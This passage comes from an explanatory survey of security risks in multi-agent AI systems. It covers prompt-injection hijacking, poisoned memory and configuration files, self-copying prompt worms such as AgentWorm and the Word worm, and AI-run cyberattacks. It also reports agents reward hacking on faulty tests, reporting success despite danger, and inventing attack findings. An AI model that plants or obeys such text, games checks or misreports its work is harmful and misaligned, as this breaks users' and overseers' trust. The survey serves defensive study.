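The reported averages are somewhat uncertain. For Round-Robin, for example, the unweighted mean of the four models' rates is 77%, not the reported 58%. Still, the attack clearly worked often, and a fixed order of agents gave no obvious protection.

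The false error used in control-flow hijacking is an instruction placed in material that an agent reads, so it fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues present the two as distinct. Their comparison shows that text suited to the coordinator's job works far better than a generic command, but not that systems which resisted the older texts were immune to prompt injection.

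One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a warning not to execute it. A third agent then executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

#### Do models trust other agents more than people?

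Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request from a user will accept it from another agent. They tried to get 18 models to install malware in three ways:

| Source of the request | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent that had read the poisoned document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

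The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the percentages overstate the contrast. A model counted as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 runs, so the table does not show how often each attack worked. The difference between the last two rows comes from only three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

The second agent may have complied because its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the command without the suspicious document around it. This explanation is simpler than a special trust in other AI systems, and a model might obey a person just as readily in that role. Whatever the reason, dividing the work separated the agent that could see the warning signs from the agent that could run the command.

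Naik and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini in the agents beneath it, a leak took 6–16 questions on average. With the models swapped, a leak took at least 84 questions, and none occurred in four of six settings. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the attacker's instructions and hidden their purpose, so the stronger model did not detect the attack. Using a better model for the coordinator may therefore improve security less than using one for the agent that reads outsiders' text.

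However, adding agents did not consistently make systems more vulnerable. With GPT-4.1 mini, adding a coordinator to the database agent made leaks more frequent, while other models showed no consistent pattern. The attacker's goal also differed between some of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4, which installed malware in Lupinacci and colleagues' test, never emailed the social security numbers when every agent in the system used it. The finding that every model complies with other agents applies to one test, with one set of roles and instructions.

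### How far one compromised agent reaches

The layout of a multi-agent system determines which agents can mislead which others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all messages go through a coordinator, and in a mesh, every agent can message every other.

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, propose several measures for attacks that spread from one agent to others:

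- **Blast radius** is the total number of agents compromised.
- **Chain length** is the number of steps from the first compromised agent to the furthest one.
- **Penetration probability**, p<sub>ij</sub>, is the chance that agent j fails to stop a malicious message from agent i.
- **Amplification** is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Above 1, an attack can snowball.

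If agent j relies on several compromised agents, its chance of being compromised is

P(j) = 1 − ∏ (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)

where the product runs over those agents. With two compromised sources and a penetration probability of 30% for each, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

The same model gives a rough comparison of layouts. Take four agents, and suppose that every link between two agents has one independent 30% chance of passing on the attack:

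| Layout | Where the attack starts | Further agents compromised, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The first agent | 0.42 |
| Star | An outer agent | 0.48 |
| Star | The coordinator | 0.90 |
| Mesh | Any agent | 1.32 |

A mesh is the worst of these because an attack blocked on one link can arrive by another. In a star, the coordinator is the most valuable target, but it is also a convenient place to check messages because they all pass through it. A chain limits an attack that starts near its end, although the last agent may hold the dangerous permissions.

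In real systems, the links between agents are neither equal nor independent. If all the agents run on the same model, a text that deceives one will probably deceive the others. Each agent may also reword the attack, and Sharma and colleagues point out that rewording can either weaken the attack or help it get past a filter.

The measures also omit much of what makes an attack harmful. Blast radius counts the ticket writer and the repair agent equally, although only the repair agent can disable an account. It is also unclear whether the repair agent in the example was compromised, since it correctly carried out an authorised order. A company would learn more from a list of the actions that each source of outside text can eventually trigger.

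### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also draw one another into bad behavior without an outside attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7% cheated.

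Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. When a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
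| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted it.

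#### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by supplying code that works. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the information about it in the record. When Vaid added that an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. The label therefore had an effect, but most agents still copied code they had been told was not acceptable.

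The habit could carry over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Most of the effect seems to depend on keeping the original conversation in the context.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code had been accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always spread, even in a large network.

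Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference reliably. Warnings had a clearer effect, as cheating after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted that the test was faulty and 30% when they did not. But in a separate team experiment, where a cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

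All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts in companies' own systems. They suggest that an attacker might need to get only one bad result past an automatic check, because every agent that reads the shared record could then use it as an example.

### Collusion and hidden signals

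Agents collude when they work together against the interests of the people they serve. Vaid's agents spread cheating by copying code from a record that everyone could read, without any secret agreement, so anyone monitoring the record could have seen it happen.

Agents can also communicate in ways that people are likely to miss. In Unit 42's demonstrations, an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the final answer, while the financial assistant's activity log recorded every message. Piccardo and colleagues describe an attack that is harder to detect. The attacker splits an instruction across several harmless-looking messages that the receiving agent puts back together, so a filter that examines one message at a time would miss it.

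Steganography, in which an agent hides a message in ordinary text, would be the hardest to detect. The log reader could, for example, signal the repair agent through the order of items in a report. Neither Unit 42's demonstrations nor Vaid's experiments involved such a code, so they are not evidence that agents invent one.

### Whether agents can check one another

Developers often add agents to make a system safer, for instance by having several review each risky action and vote. The arithmetic looks good if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers approves a harmful action 20% of the time. The chance that at least two of them do so is

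3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. But if all three read the same misleading text and always fail together, the chance remains 20%, and the company pays for two useless reviews. An attacker who can corrupt the shared evidence therefore doesn't need to win the votes one by one.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested panels of agents that reviewed changes to cloud systems, such as opening a firewall or deleting backups. A single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. A panel whose members all ran on the same model did no better, approving 21.0%. The paper's own design approved 0.3%. It combined different models with different specialist roles, gave more weight to reliable reviewers, and let certain specialists veto a change.

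The last result is impressive, but it comes from invented scenarios, and He and Yu designed both the test and the winning system. When they simulated fully correlated errors among the reviewers, the rate rose to 8.4%. Most importantly, these figures measure how often reviewers overlook a dangerous change, not how well they resist text written to deceive them. He and Yu acknowledge that an attacker can place instructions in the evidence the reviewers must read.

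A compromised reviewing agent can be worse than none, because its approval gives people a reason to stop checking. Sharma and colleagues describe an attack that makes one agent propose a harmful action and the reviewing agent approve it.

Even an accurate reviewer may not stop cheating from spreading between agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other agents could still learn from them, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them. Removing rejected work from the record might have helped more than a better reviewer.

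In the security team, a second agent that reads only the log reader's report would probably approve disabling the administrator's account, because the report is clear and the recommendation is sensible if the finding is true. An agent that reads the original logs is more likely to notice that the evidence is a sentence in a username field, but that sentence may deceive it too. Checking the account's successful logins would be more useful, because an outsider cannot add to them with failed login attempts.

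## Poisoned memory and instructions that copy themselves

The attack on the administrator's account leaves behind a ticket stating that the team found a compromised account. An agent that reads the ticket a month after the others have finished has little reason to doubt it. Saved text gives an attacker more time because the harmful action can happen in a later session. If the text also gets agents to copy it, it can reach agents the attacker can't access.

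### Where text outlives a session

A model's context disappears when a session ends, and only what the agent or its software has saved remains. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, use the term "persistent carrier" for any stored object whose content can later return to a model's context. The main kinds differ in what brings the text back:

| Carrier | How an attacker's text gets in | When an agent reads it again |
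|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | The agent saves a note about something it has read | When the software loads the memory or the agent searches it |
| Retrieval database | Someone adds a document, or the system indexes incoming mail | When a question resembles the text |
| Configuration file | The agent edits its own standing instructions | At the start of every session |
| Scheduled task file | The agent adds an item to its list of jobs | At the next scheduled run, without a request from anyone |
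| Shared document | A person or an agent writes it | When someone uses it as source material |

A retrieval database selects passages by their similarity to a query, as a retriever selects tools, so an attacker can write a passage to match a question that users are likely to ask. Like the EchoLeak email, the passage stays unused until someone asks a matching question.

Configuration files give planted text the most authority. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such files in OpenClaw: `SOUL.md`, which sets out the agent's personality, and `AGENTS.md`, which sets out its working rules. OpenClaw loads both into the system prompt at the start of each session without checking who wrote them, and by default the agent can edit them. Text that a stranger plants in `AGENTS.md` therefore has the same authority as the owner's.

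Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for carriers. It found 31 in three frameworks, which they don't name because the maintainers are still working on fixes. The frameworks place 26 of the carriers in the part of the context reserved for the user's requests and 5 in the system prompt. Planted text worked more often among the user's requests than in the system prompt, but Zha and Wang report the rates only as "high" and "lower".

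### From a saved note to an open firewall

Suppose the security team lets its coordinator keep a memory of facts about the company's network. One false entry could then cause harm as follows:

1. **Writing.** In June, an outsider types a statement into the username field of a failed login. It claims that a certain internet address belongs to the company's new backup provider. The log reader repeats this in its report, and the coordinator saves it as a fact.
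2. **Dormancy.** For six weeks no task involves the address, so the coordinator never retrieves the entry.
3. **Recall.** In August, the firewall blocks the address after a burst of suspicious traffic. An employee asks the coordinator to review the night's blocks. It searches its memory for each address and finds the note.
4. **Action.** The coordinator orders the repair agent to unblock the backup provider, which lets the attacker in.

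Neither session's log contains the whole attack, so a scan of either would probably find nothing wrong. The June log shows the outsider's sentence followed by a routine save. The August log shows the harmful action, but the only basis it records for that action is a note in the coordinator's own words. To connect the two, an investigator would need a record of which session produced each memory entry and what the agent had read before writing it.

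Zha and Wang express the pattern as an order of events:

W(f, t<sub>w</sub>) ≺ R(f, t<sub>r</sub>) ≺ A(t<sub>a</sub>), with t<sub>w</sub> < t<sub>r</sub> < t<sub>a</sub>

Untrusted text enters the carrier, a model later reads it, and the agent then takes a risky action. Each step is permitted, so a rule that checks a single step cannot recognise the attack. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Reading changes what the agent does next, whereas ordinary security treats it mainly as a threat to secrets.

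Attackers already try to plant memories in commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) observed "numerous real-world attempts" to make assistants favour a particular company in later recommendations. In its main example, a button labelled "Summarize with AI" opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes an instruction to remember a cloud provider as the best choice for business investments. Weeks later, a finance chief asks the assistant which provider to use. According to Microsoft, attackers can also plant such memories through hidden text in documents, emails and web pages, or by persuading the user to paste a prompt. These attempts might not succeed, since an assistant might not save what the prompt asks it to.

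Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that a malicious web page could make Microsoft's Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary. The memory persisted across web and work sessions until someone deleted it by hand, iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an earlier attack that chained Copilot flaws to combine lasting memory with data theft. The attack also used delayed tool invocation, in which planted text triggers a tool call only after a later event, such as the user's next message. Microsoft has fixed both sets of flaws.

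### Persistent Semantic Entities

Some planted text loses its influence quickly and some does not. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines the difference. It defines a persistent semantic entity by three properties:

- **Name binding** ties the content to a name. In the security team's case, the false claim is tied to an internet address.
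- **Event triggering** means that an event activates the content. The review of blocked addresses did this in August.
- **Cross-boundary propagation** means that the content passes from one agent to another, as when the log reader's report reached the coordinator.

The experiments covered 20 models from nine families, with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Every model was susceptible, with contamination rates from 20% to 100%. Without name binding, the rate was 0%, likely because a remark that isn't tied to a name gives the model nothing to match when the subject comes up again.

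Whether contamination lasted depended on its type. Models corrected false facts that contradicted what they had learned in training. Planted preferences, personas and instructions persisted in 100% of cases over ten turns, and larger models were no better at discarding them. A test this short cannot show what happens over months.

The division between facts and preferences may also be less reassuring than it seems. A model can correct a false claim about the capital of France because it learned the right answer in training, but it would not have learned who owns an address on a company's network. The coordinator's false note would therefore probably be as persistent as a preference.

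Contamination grew threefold along chains of agents. Searching for suspicious keywords produced systematic false alarms. Having the model verify its work in a separate context worked better, reducing contamination by 20–79%, but at least a fifth of it remained.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, usually through a software flaw. A self-copying instruction can spread without such a flaw, because it tells the agent that reads it to put the same text where another agent will read it. Researchers call an agent infected once it has taken up the text in a form that it is likely to pass on.

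#### The first demonstrations

Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built Morris II in 2024. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, Schneier quotes their abstract, which describes Morris II as the first worm designed for systems built on generative AI. When a mail assistant retrieved a poisoned message while preparing a reply, the model copied the hostile text into the outgoing email.

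The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, and hid the instructions in both text and images. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, Morris II could steal personal details from emails and send spam. Zhang and colleagues describe its spread as a single hop that ends once the assistant stops retrieving the message.

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, studied prompts that pass from one model to another in a multi-agent system. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Morris II because both relied on a shared store that keeps incoming text word for word. The system copied the text automatically, so no agent had to be persuaded that it was worth passing on.

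The 2026 work moved to agents that can edit their own files:

| Work | Carrier | Setting | Longest chain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw's `AGENTS.md` | Unmodified OpenClaw, five models | 5 hops, the most they tested | 63% over all trials |
| Zha and Wang | Scheduled task files | Three unnamed frameworks, two models | 3 hops | 100% for both models |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Messages, memory and `SOUL.md` | A coding team, and a chain of paired agents | 10 hops | 55% per contact, if the sender's `SOUL.md` is infected |

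#### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues' attack starts with a message in a group chat and then continues without the attacker:

1. An infected agent welcomes a newcomer and recommends some extra set-up steps. It sends them as text, shares a link to them, or recommends a skill that contains them.
2. The newcomer's model takes the steps for routine configuration and writes them into `AGENTS.md`.
3. At the next restart, OpenClaw loads the file and the agent carries out the attacker's command.
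4. A second rule in the file makes the agent send the same steps to others whenever it is active in a shared channel.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials and counted a trial as a success only if the target saved the text, ran the command after a restart and repeated the text in a new channel. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for links. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the planted text was still in `AGENTS.md` after five restarts.

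An infected agent could also approach its target up to three times during the conversation, which raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% after the first approach to 78%. Some agents refused to run the attacker's command but still passed the text on. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials, repeated it in 55% and ran the command in 48%. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would have missed some of those infections.

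The test channels contained little besides the attack. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower rates in real group chats, where other messages would compete for the model's attention and a person might object to a stranger's set-up steps. They also prepared the first infected agent and the malicious skills themselves. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

#### Crossing from one framework to another

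The frameworks in Zha and Wang's study periodically check a file for work to do, so planted text in that file reaches the model without anyone sending a message. If the agent then posts the text in a shared channel, other agents there can save it. Chains of three hops worked within each framework and across different ones, with no need to adapt the text to each framework. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to another that could run commands, and the second agent did what the attacker wanted.

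Both tested models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. These are small, old models, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would respond. The study is better evidence that different products share the same weakness than that a real outbreak would spread through them at that rate.

#### Mind Viruses

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas that agents pass on because a text has persuaded them. A second model, Kimi K2.5, wrote many versions of each text. The researchers kept the versions that spread best and had Kimi K2.5 alter them again.

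In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One started with instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the whole team drifted from its assignment to writing software for translating whale sounds. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Seriously harmful actions were rare even among infected agents, but in one of 20 runs an agent went as far as sending commands to the address where cloud machines keep their settings.

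When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who had to pass the idea on, few others adopted it. The second setting therefore tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, so the text could survive only in files. Some texts contained an idea, and others an instruction to take an action, such as deleting a user's files or installing a program from an unknown source. The researchers found texts that spread steadily from hop to hop for all four actions they tested.

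Agents that saved the text in `SOUL.md` infected 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. The second group mostly failed because they never brought the subject up. This fits Zha and Wang's emphasis on carriers that software loads automatically, since text in an ordinary file has no effect until the agent opens it.

#### The Word worm

Måløy showed in July 2026 that self-copying text works in a commercial office product. He hid the instructions in a Word document as small white letters on a white background. Word strips colour and font size before passing the text to Copilot, so the model receives the hidden instructions as ordinary text.

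When a victim used the document as a source for a report, Copilot halved the report's financial figures. It also copied the hidden text into the new file, because the text presented this as a rule for tracking sources. Willison (2026) notes in *AI Worming through Word* that white-on-white instructions are familiar from job applications, but that these were the first he had seen that were designed to copy themselves.

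The new report could infect the next document even after the original file was gone. Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching the victim's OneDrive, according to iTnews. The text spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is in its context, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Merely opening or sharing the file was not shown to activate the text, according to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*. Måløy's demonstration showed that the chain works but did not measure how often.

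### When copying becomes an outbreak

Suppose that each infected agent passes the text to k others and that a share p of them adopt it. The attack's amplification, the average number of new infections per infected agent, is then k × p, and the attack grows from round to round only if

kp > 1

With four contacts per agent, a modest change in p makes the difference between an attack that fades and one that grows:

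| k | p | kp | New infections in round 5 | New infections in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 10 | 110 |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They are averages for a scenario that starts with one infected agent, and the last two columns are powers of kp.

Papadopoulos and colleagues express the condition as a minimum number of contacts, 1/p. At their measured rate of 55%, an infected agent would have to meet at least two others. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round and multiplied by their success rates of 40–84%, which gives between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per agent.

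They then projected the attack onto 40,000 agents. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round, about 95–97% of all agents would end up infected. If owners cleaned half of them, 37–58% still would. The projection depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that every agent meets five others per round and that laboratory success rates hold for all of them.

The simple condition leaves out much that affects a real outbreak:

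- **Chance.** Even at kp = 1.6, the first agent fails with all four of its contacts 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 13%, of the time, and the attack ends there.
- **Repeated contacts.** Agents that work together keep meeting the same few others. Once those are infected, further messages gain the attacker nothing.
- **Unequal agents.** One coordinator may reach a hundred agents while most reach two, and a text that persuades one model may fail with the next.
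- **Removal.** Owners delete infected files, and software updates can do so by accident.
- **Time.** A text in a scheduled file may move on within minutes, while one in a Word document waits for somebody to write another report.

The two numbers also depend on each other. When Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced private messages with a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one post could reach many more readers. But agents were more suspicious of posts, other posts distracted them, and any reposts weakened the text. The method that had worked for private messages produced no successful mind virus there. Only a hybrid achieved moderate spread. It used an installation script that overwrote `SOUL.md` directly once the agent ran it.

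### What stopped the spread in experiments

#### Loss of meaning

Models reword what they pass on, and a harmful idea can disappear as they do. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a text about American dominance had become one about the importance of Linux by a late hop. It still spread as well as before but kept little of the original idea. In the AgentWorm trials, "Coordinator directive" weakened to "Peer suggestion". Chains of direct messages in those trials averaged 3.0 hops, compared with 4.1 for links and 4.8 for skills, which deliver the same file every time.

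This obstacle was weak against attackers who adapted. Papadopoulos and colleagues' search found texts that asked each agent to copy them exactly, and these kept their meaning over many hops. Zha and Wang automatically revised their texts by testing them against simulated summaries and paraphrases. More of the instructions to save and spread the text then survived, although the exact wording still tended to get lost. An attacker can also avoid the problem by spreading a link instead.

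#### Refusal by the model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain experiments. It deleted the planted text from its own `SOUL.md` and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its `SOUL.md` was empty. General capability did not predict resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

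Papadopoulos and colleagues did test whether models still refuse when the attacker adapts. Their search found no text that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even for harmless actions, and it never got Claude Haiku 4.5 to spread a text that stole secrets. But they describe the search as basic and unoptimised, and it didn't use known jailbreaks.

Måløy had more success against Copilot by persisting. He reported the Word worm on 6 March 2026, and by early April Microsoft had released a version in which his wording no longer worked, but a reworded text did. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had the attack working again on the newer GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Microsoft told The Register it had "addressed the findings". Måløy maintains that the fixes stopped particular texts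 but left the general method open, and his success with a reworded text after the first fix supports him.

#### A warning in the system prompt

In the chain experiments, adding one paragraph to `SOUL.md` about patterns of thought that spread themselves made agents almost completely immune. The protection held against new texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved specifically to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its files.

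Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from the OpenClaw community and tested them on four models:

| Warning in the agent's files | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| General caution with links and outside commands | 55% |
| The same, plus a rule that outside content is data and never an instruction | 53% |
| The same, plus a ban on changing configuration files at an outsider's request | 37% |

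The researchers did not rewrite the attack to defeat these rules, so an attacker who adapted might do better still. Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. The models were different, infected agents in the AgentWorm trials could try again after a refusal, and many of the attacks arrived as skills. Also, only the warning in the chain experiments explicitly described self-spreading text. When the strongest AgentWorm warning failed, the usual reason was that the model found the warning and the planted steps in the same file and followed the steps, which were more specific.

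Sandboxing, which works outside the model, was more dependable. When Zhang and colleagues confined the agent's tools to a sandbox that discards file changes, the attack failed every time because the text never reached the real `AGENTS.md`. When they instead blocked the attacker's shell commands, agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because editing a file and sending a message don't require a shell.

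### Attempts and outbreaks in the wild

None of these self-copying texts is known to have caused an outbreak. Morris II was tested only in a controlled environment, not on a public email assistant, according to IBM. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents on isolated systems, as did Zha and Wang. The Word worm affected a product that companies use every day, but Gridinsoft found no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

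In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that this happened in simulated environments and that OpenAI saw no effect outside them. The finding still matters because an automated search found the kind of self-copying text that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

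Moltbook, where tens of thousands of agents interacted at its peak, is the closest thing to a field test. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text there, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Agents can also leave lasting text for one another when no attacker is involved. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, describes how AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki, which they used as a message board.

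Attackers may have had easier options than self-copying instructions. On a social network where any post can reach any agent, an attacker can flood the site with ordinary automated posts. In many current teams, all agents share one machine, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to that machine and gains little by infecting the rest.

Self-copying text is more useful to an attacker when the valuable agent is several steps away from anything an outsider can write to, as the security team's repair agent is. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such arrangements to become more common as companies give agents specialised jobs. They also point out that an established infection would be hard to remove. If the owner cleaned one agent at a time, the others could reinfect it, so the owner would have to reset most of the network at once.

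## AI agents that carry out cyberattacks

An agent can break into computers because an outsider has hijacked it, because its user is a criminal, or because it goes too far in a legitimate task. The three cases differ in who wants the harm:

| Case | Who wants the harmful action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | An outsider who plants text | The security team's repair agent lets a stranger through the firewall |
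| Attacker's own agent | The agent's user | The stranger has an agent try stolen passwords on the company's servers |
| Overreaching agent | Nobody | The team asks an agent to attack a test network, and it breaks into another company's network |

Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, divides the risks to companies in much the same way. An attacker's own agent follows its user's instructions, as it is designed to, so the obstacles are the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring. Neither helps much if the attacker runs a freely available model on private machines.

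One operation can combine these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which revealed the vendor's keys for several AI services. The criminal used the stolen keys to run further attacks on the vendor and unrelated targets.

### Dividing an attack among agents

Attackers organise agents much as companies do. A coordinator splits the operation into subtasks, such as mapping a network or sorting stolen files, and gives them to sub-agents. MCP servers connect the agents to ordinary security tools, including network scanners and password crackers. Companies use many of these tools to test their own defences. The agents save their findings in files, so an attacker can resume the operation after a break or hand it to someone else.

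AI agents mainly reduce the human attention that a cyberattack requires. Scanners could already check thousands of machines, but a person had to read the results and decide what to try next. Agents now do much of that work, on several targets at once.

Dividing an attack among sub-agents also hides its purpose from them. A sub-agent checking whether a password works may not have enough context to distinguish an attack from a security test. The attacker benefits from the same loss of context that led the security team's repair agent to disable an innocent administrator's account.

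### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

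The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords inside a network, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how long each side worked:

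| Task | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes, to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes, to review the results and approve what to take |

At its peak, the system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type them. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs, and the group's development work went into connecting them.

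Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure is imprecise because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests, and could see only what the group did with Claude. It also measures the quantity of work rather than its importance. A person might spend only ten minutes choosing a ministry as the target, which would count as little work even though it determines the purpose of the whole operation.

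### Campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from the following months up to August 2026. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI now carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations. The attackers ranged from suspected state groups to individuals.

Some of these operations were very fast. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a separate campaign, investigated by Google, in which a group of agents stole thousands of credentials in under six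 hours. That attacker had broken into a company's cloud systems before setting up the agents.

A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Defenders have long relied on new detection rules to make attackers spend weeks on new tools. If agents can replace the tools quickly, a new rule delays the attacker much less.

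A Chinese-speaking group had agents search for unknown flaws in security products, even while the operators were away. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The case therefore doesn't show that agents can turn beginners into spies.

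### A worm that reasons about its targets

A traditional computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it uses stops its spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that devises an attack for each machine it encounters. The prototype breaks into computers and installs its own software there, unlike worms made only of text.

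The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that anyone can download and run on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as internet-connected devices, send their prompts to the machines with GPUs. Closing an account with an AI company or switching off one central server therefore would not stop the worm.

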